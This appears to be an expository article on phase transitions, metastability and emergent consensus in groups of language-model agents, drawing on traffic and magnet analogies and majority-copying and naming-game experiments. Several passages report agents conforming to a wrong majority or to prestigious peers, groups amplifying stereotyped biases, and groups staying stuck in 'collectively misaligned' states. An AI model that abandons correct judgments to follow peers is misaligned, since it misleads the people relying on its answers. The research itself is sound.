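# Phase transitions and emergent collective behaviour in multi-agent AI systems: what testing can and cannot reveal

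## What phase transitions and emergence mean for groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts. Today it is usually a large language model with some software around it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another, such as trading programs in the same market or language models that exchange drafts and vote on them. These groups can settle into a collective pattern of behaviour that no one designed. They can also switch abruptly to a different pattern when an operator adds a few agents, rewords an instruction or changes who communicates with whom. Physicists call this kind of abrupt qualitative change a phase transition, as when water freezes, and researchers have begun to apply the physicists' vocabulary and some of their mathematics to groups of AI agents.

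In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation even though those systems would soon be interacting. The practical worry is that even if every agent passes its own tests, the group could behave in ways those tests did not reveal. Road traffic can illustrate all the terms needed to discuss this problem.

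### Cars on a ring

In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues had college students drive identical cars around a flat ring 314 metres in circumference. They told the students to drive safely, each in their own manner, at a target speed of 30 km/h. The ring had no junctions, lights or narrow stretches. With 25 cars, traffic flowed freely. With 32 or 34, clusters of slow cars formed and dissolved. In one session with 30 cars, a jam of nearly stationary cars moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h. The team estimated that the transition from free to jammed flow occurred between 25 and 28 cars, or 0.08 to 0.09 cars per metre.

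In road traffic, the density of cars is the control parameter, a condition whose gradual change can switch the behaviour of the whole group. The spread of the cars' speeds can serve as the order parameter, a number that summarises the state of the group. This spread is small when everyone moves smoothly and large in a jam. Free flow and jammed flow are two regimes, meaning qualitatively different patterns of collective behaviour. In a group of AI agents, the control parameter might be the number of agents or how strongly each imitates the others, and the order parameter might be the margin by which one opinion leads.

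A road test of each car and driver alone would have found nothing wrong, because a single car on an empty ring has no other car to queue behind. Individual behaviour still matters, since somewhat different drivers, on the same ring and in similar numbers, produced a different collective result. On the first day the drivers were so cautious that the fluctuations in speed did not grow with density, and the team left most of that day's sessions out of its main analysis.

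The sessions with 28 to 30 cars showed both free and jammed flow at the same density. A simulation helps explain how that can happen. In *Metastable States in Cellular Automata for Traffic Flow*, Barlovic, Santen and colleagues (1998) simulated cars moving along a road of 7.5-metre cells in steps of about a second. Each car speeds up if it can, brakes to avoid the car ahead and occasionally slows down at random. Another rule makes stopped cars slow to start, and in the main version they fail to pull away three times out of four. With this rule, the outcome depends on how the simulation begins over a certain range of densities. Evenly spaced cars keep flowing, while the same number of cars released from one long queue stay jammed. A regime's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a group ends up in that regime.

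Free flow in this range can be metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but a rare fluctuation can end it. In one run, with 60 cars on a 3-kilometre ring, traffic flowed freely for about 93,000 steps, or roughly 26 hours of simulated driving, before random slowing set off a jam. Observing only the first simulated day would have shown no jam. The jam would cut the flow from about 0.75 cars a second to 0.43, according to the approximate formulas in Barlovic and colleagues. The model also shows hysteresis, or dependence on history. If cars are added slowly to a clear road, the flow stays high past the density at which a jam could persist. Once a jam has formed, removing those cars does not clear it.

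### Jumps, gradual onsets and steep slopes

Physicists classify phase transitions by how the order parameter changes at the transition. Kadanoff (2009) illustrates this with a magnet in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. Below a critical temperature, reversing a weak external field flips the magnetisation abruptly, which is a discontinuous or "first-order" transition. If the magnet is cooled through the critical temperature with no field applied, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, which is a continuous transition.

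A piece of mathematics that goes back to the physicist Lev Landau produces both. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a study of how one component of a language model learns to copy, sets it out in an appendix. Let m be the order parameter, for instance the majority's margin in a group that is choosing between two options, with 0 for an even split and +1 or −1 for unanimity. Give every value of m a cost S(m), and let low-cost states be the likely ones. The picture is a landscape with a ball that tends to rest in a valley. For a continuous transition take

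S(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive,

where r is the control parameter. While r is positive there is one valley, at m = 0. Once r turns negative the middle becomes a hump, and valleys open on either side at m = ±√(−r/u). With u = 1, r = −0.01 gives a margin of 0.1 and r = −0.04 gives 0.2. The group leans to one side, slightly at first.

For a jump, take instead

S(m) = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶

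and set w = v = 1. As r falls, two outer valleys appear at r = 0.25, well away from the middle, at a margin of about 0.71. They become the deepest points of the landscape at r ≈ 0.19. The middle valley, however, survives until r = 0, so a divided group can stay divided through that whole interval if nothing jolts it, and then go straight to unanimity. Raising r again does not bring the group back at r = 0. It stays in the outer valley until that valley vanishes at 0.25. Between 0 and 0.25 both regimes are available, and history decides which one an observer finds. This is the logic of the 28-to-30-car sessions in miniature.

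A steep curve can also appear without a phase transition. Physicists call a rapid but smooth change a crossover, and one has already been seen in language-model agents that looked like a phase transition. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small open-weight model on a square grid, with between 10 and 35 agents to a side. Each agent held a "yes" or a "no". One agent at a time saw its four neighbours' answers and chose its own next state. The control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, and the order parameter was the average of all the answers. With two of the three models tested, the grid was strongly aligned at low temperature and became disordered as the temperature rose. For Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the change was so sharp that a standard measure of how it grows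 with grid size came out at 1.75 ± 0.13, matching the textbook value of 1.75 for a two-dimensional magnet.

It was a coincidence. De Nobili also used the log of every update to estimate how much an answer depended on the neighbours and how much on the model's own preference for one of the two words. The neighbours' influence in Phi-4-mini was close to zero. At low temperature, the model's own preference was strong enough to give one answer more than 99% of the time when the neighbours were evenly split, but it had faded almost completely by a temperature of about 0.3. The agents gave the same answer because they shared a bias, and they all lost it at the same setting. De Nobili points out that agreement among such copies is no stronger evidence than one agent answering many times. This is reassuring for testing, because a shift of this kind should show up in a test of one agent at several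 temperatures. The dangerous shifts are those caused by the neighbours' influence.

### Why a finite group has no exact transition

Strictly speaking, no finite group of agents can undergo a phase transition, however large it is. Kadanoff explains that statistical physics derives a system's collective properties from a sum over all its possible configurations, each of which contributes a smooth, positive term. For ten agents that each hold a yes-or-no opinion, the sum has 1,024 terms. A finite sum of smooth, positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so the properties calculated from it cannot break or jump. A break or jump requires an infinite sum.

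A finite system has a curve that gets steeper as the system grows. In the Landau picture, the odds between two valleys depend exponentially on the difference in their depths multiplied by the size of the system. Suppose the size is the number of agents and the depths differ by 0.01. The odds in favour of the deeper valley are then 1.1 to 1 with ten agents, 2.7 to 1 with a hundred, and about 22,000 to 1 with a thousand. A difference in depth too small to notice in a small trial can therefore mean that a large deployment will almost certainly end up in the deeper valley.

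Philosophers of physics have turned this into a formal puzzle: real systems are finite and show phase transitions, yet theory defines a phase transition as a mathematical singularity, which no finite system can have. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) finds it hard to deny that transitions occur and more plausible to deny that real ones arise as singularities. Working scientists mostly adopt this view without comment, but Barlovic and colleagues say so openly. They concede that their long-lived free flow might disappear on an infinitely long road, but argue that the infinite limit is the wrong one to study for practical purposes because roads and observation times are finite.

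For a few dozen or a few hundred agents, the defensible meaning of "phase transition" is a qualitative change that occurs over a narrow range of the control parameter, with that range shrinking as the group grows. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) applies it to a boundary, located on a finite grid of task settings, beyond which agents stop succeeding reliably. Such a boundary is useful to know about, but calling it a phase transition does not justify assuming that the rest of the physics applies. Repeating an experiment at several group sizes is the obvious way to check whether a change meets the stricter definition, but the results can mislead, as the Phi-4-mini grid shows, unless someone also measures whether the agents influence one another.

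### More is different

"Emergence" is the usual word for collective behaviour that is absent from the parts. The standard reference is the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, but denied that knowing them is enough to reconstruct the world. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

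Anderson's best example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second, so averaged over time, the molecule is as symmetrical as the laws that govern it. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and when Anderson wrote, nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts, so it keeps its handedness. The same laws govern every molecule in the series, but as the parts become heavier and more numerous, the molecules eventually stop showing the symmetry of those laws. Anderson called this broken symmetry. A close analogue occurs in the Curie–Weiss model of mutual imitation, where agents that individually have no preference between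 two options collectively commit to one.

Two of Anderson's caveats bear on AI agents. He allowed that there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and truly complex biological or cultural ones. He also thought that reasoning upwards from the parts was extremely hard, though he did not rule it out. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they explained it. Some definitions of emergence go further. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call behaviour emergent when it arises through interaction and cannot be deduced or explained from the behaviour of the individual components.

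It is more useful to call a pattern emergent when no agent shows it alone. Also requiring that the pattern be unpredictable from the agents' rules seems too strong. Traffic jams are a clear case of emergence, yet Barlovic and colleagues derived the flow of jammed traffic, to a good approximation, from the rules for individual cars in a few lines of algebra. Whether a pattern can be predicted is better treated as a separate question, as is the claim that some group outcomes are unpredictable in principle.

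### How a small outside change removes a regime

Hammond and colleagues define phase transitions in a way that applies to finite systems. They treat a multi-agent system as a dynamical system, which is a set of variables that change over time according to equations with fixed parameters. If the agents do not learn, the variables are their actions and the state of their environment. If they do learn, the variables also include their strategies, and the parameters also include settings such as the learning rate. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system moves towards from anywhere nearby. A phase transition happens when a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents or a shift in the situations the agents meet, pushes a parameter past a point at which an attractor appears or disappears. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation. The second Landau landscape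 shows both changes, with the outer valleys appearing at r = 0.25 and the middle one disappearing at r = 0.

Hammond and colleagues take their example from work by Leonardos and Piliouras in 2022 on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. Such agents have an exploration setting, which controls how often they try something other than their current best option. Changing it can alter the number and stability of the equilibria in a game, and in theory the effects on the agents' performance have no upper bound. An engineer might well adjust this innocuous-looking setting without repeating any group test. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited, because most theoretical and empirical work on such dynamics has used small abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

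This account uses a different idealisation from Kadanoff's, since a bifurcation can occur with only two learners, whereas the physicists' singularity requires infinitely many particles. In its simplest form, though, the bifurcation account leaves out chance. When chance is included, a group can leave a regime long before that regime's attractor disappears, as the sixty simulated cars did after 26 hours. A tester can therefore be wrong in two ways. The regime that passed the test may no longer exist under the new conditions, or it may still exist but the group may have left it by chance.

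### When the score creates the jump

There is also a less interesting reason why a graph might show a sudden change, and it deserves checking first. The best-known case concerns single models. In the early 2020s researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be missing from smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produced most of the abruptness. If a task counts as passed only when L steps are all correct, and each step is correct with probability p, the pass rate is roughly p multiplied by itself L times. (The steps are not really independent, as they admit, but the approximation matched the data well.) For a task of ten steps:

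| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A 15-percentage-point improvement in each step's success rate becomes a 49-point improvement in the pass rate. The distortion is worse when the success rate per step is low. With p = 0.5, the task succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of a hundred items will usually record no successes and the ability will look absent.

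They checked this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. The ability to do longer sums appeared suddenly as models got larger when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong digits. Larger test sets also showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

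The argument did not account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures and still found a tipping point once a model's pre-training error fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Models that differ only in their random starting point can improve differently with scale, some steadily and others in a leap. The probability of acquiring the skill changes smoothly, while individual outcomes fall into separate clusters.

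Both lessons carry over to groups of agents. Suppose an experimenter scores ten agents on whether they reach unanimity, and each agent picks the popular answer independently. If the probability of picking it rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the rate of unanimity on that answer rises from 11% to 60%, even though the agents don't influence each other. Reporting the size of the majority instead avoids the false impression of a sudden collective change. Averaging, however, can hide a real difference between regimes. Pooling the free and jammed stretches of traffic at 28 to 30 cars gives a middling mean flow that describes neither. A graded score therefore needs to be reported with its distribution across repeated runs, where two regimes appear as separate clusters of outcomes.

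## How agreement appears when agents copy the majority

Copying the majority is one of the simplest ways for agents to influence one another. The Curie–Weiss model of a magnet describes similar behaviour in atoms. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, rather than with particular neighbours. This kind of approximation is called a mean-field model. Researchers have applied statistical physics to human opinion since the 1970s. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of that work, explains that an even-handed choice between two options corresponds to a magnet with no external field, while a built-in preference, such as one for the status quo, acts as a bias. The magnet is a loose analogy for people, but it is accurate enough to use in calculations about language models that read a list of one another's votes.

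### Fifty agents and two letters

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each held one of two opinions, "k" or "z", neither better than the other. At each step a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and were not asked to agree, though the prompt called the others "your friends".

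Language models tend to prefer some letters to others, so the program kept swapping the names of the two opinions at random. This cancelled mild preferences, but not the preference for "yes" over "no", which was so strong that some agents stuck to "yes" even when all the others said "no".

Each run began with an even split and gave every agent ten turns on average. In 20 runs with 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous every time, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed.

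To explain the difference, the team measured how an agent's choice depended on the state of the group. Let m be the margin of the first opinion, the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and is almost a straight line of slope 1 near zero. Only β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, differs between models. Suppose 50 agents are split 30 to 20, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0, an agent ignores the others and picks the leading opinion half the time. With β = 1, it picks the leading opinion 60% of the time, and with β = 2, 69%. Nine of the ten models fitted the curve well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went slightly against small majorities.

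### Why the threshold is β = 1

The formula for P(m) describes one agent's response. Getting from there to the behaviour of the group takes only a few lines. Write each opinion as +1 or −1, so that m is the average opinion. An update removes the old opinion of a randomly chosen agent, which is m on average, and puts a new one in its place. The new opinion is +1 with probability P(m) and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). Over one round, in which each agent gets one turn on average, the margin therefore drifts at the rate

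tanh(βm) − m,

and it comes to rest where

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies m = tanh(βm), but the group may not stay there. For a small lead, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the drift is close to (β − 1)m. If β is below 1, a small lead shrinks and the group remains divided. If β is above 1, the lead grows until the curve flattens enough for tanh(βm) to equal m again.

| β | Average new opinion when the lead is 0.10 | Margin where the group settles | Split among 100 agents |
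|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 50 to 50 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 83 to 17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 98 to 2 |

An agent with β = 0.9 and an agent with β = 1.2 are hard to tell apart. When shown a 55-to-45 split, they pick the leading side about 54% and 56% of the time, a difference that takes thousands of queries to establish. Yet a group of agents with β = 0.9 stays divided, while a group with β = 1.2 ends up at 83 to 17. The rules favour neither letter, so chance decides which one wins, an example in language models of what Anderson called broken symmetry.

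The transition is continuous. Just above the threshold, the margin is roughly √(3(β − 1)), or about 0.17 at β = 1.01. The transition follows the first Landau landscape, with r = 1 − β and u = ⅓.

### From a large majority to a unanimous one

A margin of 0.96 still leaves two dissenters in a hundred, and De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only if everyone agreed. That requires a stronger majority force. Imagine that all N agents already agree. The chance that the next one dissents anyway is 1 − P(1), or about e^(−2β) when β is large. In a round of N updates, the expected number of dissenters is then N·e^(−2β), which falls below one when

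β > (ln N)/2.

De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold through a longer derivation, which compares the distance between the settled margin and 1 with the size of the random fluctuations around that margin. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time needed for unanimity grows only logarithmically with the group's size, but below it unanimity requires a rare fluctuation, and the expected wait grows exponentially.

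The threshold at β = 1 does not depend on the number of agents, and it marks a phase transition in the usual sense. The threshold for unanimity rises slowly as agents are added, so for any fixed β, groups above a certain size almost never agree completely. The unanimity threshold is therefore a finite-size effect, meaning a difference in behaviour that exists because the group is small.

In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. Each of these models therefore has a critical group size, where the falling β meets the rising threshold. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) gives the published estimates as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tried. The evidence at the top of that range is thin, because the preprint's figures for how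 long GPT-4 Turbo took to agree came from three runs at 500 agents and one at 1,000.

These sizes mark the loss of unanimity, which is easy to misread as a breakdown of order. At its critical size of 80, a GPT-4o group has a β of about 2.2, and the equation for m then puts 79 of the 80 agents on the same side. A somewhat larger group would lose its unanimity but keep an overwhelming majority, which would disappear only if β kept falling to 1. The all-or-nothing score makes the change look more drastic than it is, much as it does with the emergent abilities of single models.

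### Newer models do not weaken in the same way

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and several newer models do not show the decline in β. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, gave the original prompt to six models. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B again followed slight majorities less reliably as the list grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed them almost perfectly at every length. For DeepSeek's chat model, β stayed at about 1.9.

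Itkin defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1, so the resulting figures, such as about 900 agents for GPT-4o, measure something different from the published 80. The choice of definition can also determine whether there is a limit at all. With β fixed at 1.9, DeepSeek agents will form a majority in a group of any size, so Itkin gives them no limit, whereas the unanimity criterion gives them a limit of about 45.

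Researchers disagree about why β fell with group size in the older models. De Marzo and colleagues first suspected that the models might be bad at counting, so they showed them strings of k's and z's and asked which letter was more frequent. On 501-letter strings split almost evenly between the two, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly follows majorities. Accuracy also changed little with string length. They concluded that the social form of the question was responsible. Itkin instead attributes the fall to perception. When the prompt to GPT-4o included the tally of votes, its β no longer fell with group size.

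Another of Itkin's tests helps reconcile the two findings. When GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, its answers stayed equally sharp at every group size. It can evidently compare the two sides of a long list, but it does so less reliably when asked which opinion to support, unless the prompt gives the tally. (The tally also made the prompt a sentence longer, which Itkin did not control for separately.) In practice, the same model can produce different collective behaviour depending on whether it is shown "62 for, 38 against" or a list of the hundred votes.

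Newer measurements by the original research group agree with Itkin's. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents with GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew. The study also replaced the arbitrary letters with real opinions and the "friends" with "AI agents", so the change cannot be attributed to the models alone. Still, the idea that large groups of agents naturally fail to agree now seems to hold only for particular models and prompts.

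### When the agents have a preference

Real opinions bring a bias with them. The 2026 study covers nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, most of them political, and adds a term h for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A positive h favours the first opinion. The group now settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1 and h is small enough, this equation has two stable solutions, one on the side the agents prefer and one on the other side. The second is metastable, because each agent sees a large majority and follows it. The limit on h is

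√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. It comes to about 0.05 for β = 1.2, 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. The more strongly agents conform, the stronger the preference that a majority can override.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every run ended there. From splits in between, some runs settled on one opinion and some on the other. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model had only one stable state, returning to renewable energy from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B also had only one stable state on the gender pair.

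De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary for this kind of trap directly. For each of the nine models, they took 20 random pairs and started ten runs with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. The formula separated the pairs where the majority stayed on that side from those where it returned to the favoured side. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of all the pairs fell on the metastable side of the boundary, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

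The term "collective misalignment" for the trapped state is stronger than the evidence supports. It means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, and some of the hundred opinion pairs are matters of taste, such as cats against dogs or pizza against pasta. Still, the mechanism is the same whatever the state is called. A test that always starts from an even split samples one basin of attraction and cannot show that another exists.

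### Wording, format and who sees whom

The value of β depends on both the model and the prompt. In the original experiments, two of five rewordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different response curve, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed. In the later study, testing five introductions to the same list left the S-shape intact but changed β and h, in some cases enough to move a pair of opinions across the metastable boundary. The description of the peers also matters. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which models judged simple images correctly when alone but often conformed to a group that was wrong. They conformed more to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots".

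Context windows and the cost of text also limit how much of a discussion each agent can read. According to *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), partial reading may lead groups judging whether a statement is true to a consensus that most members did not start with. With one of the paper's three models, groups agreed with whatever the claim asserted, whether or not it was true.

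The pattern of connections between agents also matters. The Curie–Weiss model suits these experiments because every agent reads everyone's opinion. When De Nobili placed Llama 3.1 8B agents on a square grid and showed each one only its four neighbours, the agents influenced one another, but their agreement did not extend over the long distances typical of a system at a critical point.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that format can decide a collective outcome. The experiment used 17 agents on a circle, each with its own slow drift. At every step, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. The program then moved it by a fixed distance K, called the coupling, in the chosen direction. The agents were not told to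 come together. The order parameter was the length of the average of the agents' positions, with each position treated as an arrow from the centre of the circle. It is 1 if all the agents coincide and close to 0 if they are evenly spread.

The descriptions took two main forms. One was a six-number summary that shows whether the others form one, two or three clusters but omits finer detail. The other was a 24-bin histogram, in two versions that differed only in their bin labels. At each coupling, the runs for both models and all the descriptions started from the same six arrangements and lasted 100 steps. The table shows how many runs ended with the order parameter at 0.9 or higher.

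| Model | Coupling K | Six-number summary | Histogram, bin centres | Histogram, bin intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.08 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.15 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Switching between these formats took GPT-5.4 mini from complete alignment to none and had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 at the stronger coupling, so no format was safe or risky in itself. An engineer would probably see the choice as a way to save tokens.

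The summary leaves out some detail, which could explain part of the effect. To separate content from presentation, Ezaki and colleagues took 48 states from the runs and showed each one to single agents in all the formats. Even switching between the two histograms, which carry identical information, changed GPT-5.4 mini's choices about three times as much as repeating the same question did. Laying out the same six numbers as a table also changed some answers, and adding irrelevant text changed more. They did not run groups with the table or the added text, so it is still unknown whether presentation alone can switch a group between synchronised and scattered.

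### Too little randomness

In the Curie–Weiss account, randomness keeps agents from agreeing, but the most recent models show almost none. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in November 2026. Each query showed an agent only its own state and its neighbours' states. Under a scoring rule that rewarded matching more neighbours, every model sided with the majority in 256 of 256 queries, so β was practically infinite. Even when instructed to behave like an atom at a given temperature, the models returned the likelier answer every time.

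Agents this consistent are good at agreeing but can be bad at tasks that require them to differ. Wang arranged 81 agents on a triangular lattice and asked them to divide three roles so that no two neighbours had the same one. An agent can get stuck with one conflict when switching to either of the other roles would give it more. Wang offered the agents an optional tool, a die that picks a role at random with weights the agent sets. Before running any group, Wang measured how often a single stuck agent used the die to change roles. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 21 of 96 queries, and the other three models almost never did. In a simple simulation using these rates, Claude Opus 5.5 had a 94% chance of removing every conflict within 40 rounds, and the other models had at most an 8% chance.

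Claude Opus 5.5 groups eliminated all conflicts at round 22 from one starting arrangement and at round 34 from another. From the first arrangement, groups of the other models were still stuck at round 40, with 17, 17 and 22 conflicts.

A second task put twelve agents on a looped track with three lanes, six travelling each way. Each agent saw two cells ahead and two behind, and all shared the goal of moving smoothly with few clashes. The prompts with and without the die differed by one sentence. In all four runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the traffic sorted into one-way lanes, with or without the die. With GPT-6.2 Astra, this happened in one run of four, which used the die. Without the die, about three of its twelve agents were blocked in an average round. The direction that ended up in the inner lane varied from run to run, so this too was a broken symmetry.

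These results come from a handful of runs on small systems, and Wang says they show nothing yet about phase transitions. They do show that a stronger tendency to take the locally best option does not always produce order, since it makes a group of voters unanimous but can leave a group of workers stuck.

### One size and one wording

Suppose a tester starts 50 agents from an even split, all with the same prompt, and they become unanimous within a few rounds. If the agents have no preference between the options, β is probably about 2 or more for that group size and prompt. A test of a single agent without peers could not have shown this.

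The result from the smaller group is weak evidence about how 500 agents will behave. Even if β stays at exactly 2, the larger group will settle with about eleven dissenters at any moment, and it will not reach unanimity in practice because the β needed for that has risen to 3.1. If β falls with size, as GPT-4o's did, the minority will be larger still. If β rises, as it may with newer models, agreement will be faster and harder to undo. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) finds that size can matter in other ways in games where agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a shared name.

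Unanimity also does not prove that the agents copied one another, because a strong shared preference produces the same result, as it did on De Nobili's grid. The quickest way to tell the two causes apart is to start some runs with nearly all the agents on the side they do not prefer. If the group moves back to its preferred side, preference outweighs copying for that prompt. If the group stays where it started, copying is strong enough to hold it in a state that it would not have reached from an even split.

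## How group size and committed minorities change what a group settles on

In the majority-copying experiments, every agent read a list of everyone's opinions. Many agents instead deal with one partner at a time and never see the whole group. They can still end up sharing a convention, an arbitrary choice that is useful only if others make it too, such as a name for something or a message format. Researchers study how this happens using the naming game, which they have also run with human volunteers.

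### The naming game

In Flint et al.'s version, a program draws two agents at random. Each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each then learns what its partner picked, and the program draws a new pair. An agent's memory covers only its last five encounters. A round has as many encounters as there are agents, so each agent plays twice per round on average.

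The game does not reward agreement across the whole group, and the prompt does not mention a group. It describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", in which each player tries to maximise its own points, and asks what Player 1 should pick next. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the partner keeps changing.

If the partner will say a given word with probability p, picking that word earns 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, on average. The best pick is therefore the word the partner is more likely to say, however small the difference. The rules favour neither word, but one that gets ahead in the agents' memories tends to get further ahead.

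### A preference that needs a history

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with live models that chose between the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 queries, which is consistent with chance. Yet all 40 groups of 24 such agents settled on M. They call this collective bias, meaning that the groups' outcomes favour one option even though the agents' first choices do not.

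They traced the preference to the third encounter. After one encounter, agents whose letter had matched kept it more than 99% of the time, and agents whose letter had not matched switched 97% of the time. Averaged over the possible first encounters, agents still showed no significant preference for either letter. The asymmetry appeared in agents that had failed to match twice, once with each letter. Those that had played Q and then M picked M next 55% of the time, while those that had played M and then Q picked M 85% of the time. If agents treated the two letters alike, these figures would add up to 100% even if the order of play mattered, but they add up to 140%.

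The single agent therefore already had the bias, but a tester could find it only by giving the agent a history. A version of the model without instruction tuning also developed a bias, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence is weaker for some models. Llama 3 70B groups chose the same letter in all 40 runs and Llama 2 70B groups in 36 of 40, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups split 26 to 14. Forty flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

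### Amplified, created and reversed

Flint et al. extended the experiment to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", it amplified the agents' existing preference for "Mexican". With "White" and "African", groups of nearly neutral agents came to favour "African". With "straight" and "gay", groups of agents that initially leaned towards "straight" more often settled on "gay".

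The direction also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". The standard mathematical version of the game, in which each agent's lean doesn't change with experience, reproduces only the amplification. That fits the explanation from the third encounter, since creating or reversing a preference seems to require responses that do change with experience.

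Flint et al. also use the term "collective misalignment" to mean only a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. An agent that uses "gay" as a code word because its partners do is not expressing a view.

### Why larger groups become predictable

Group size determines how reliably the favoured word wins. The table gives the results for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", next to a rough calculation.

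| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 72% | 74% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

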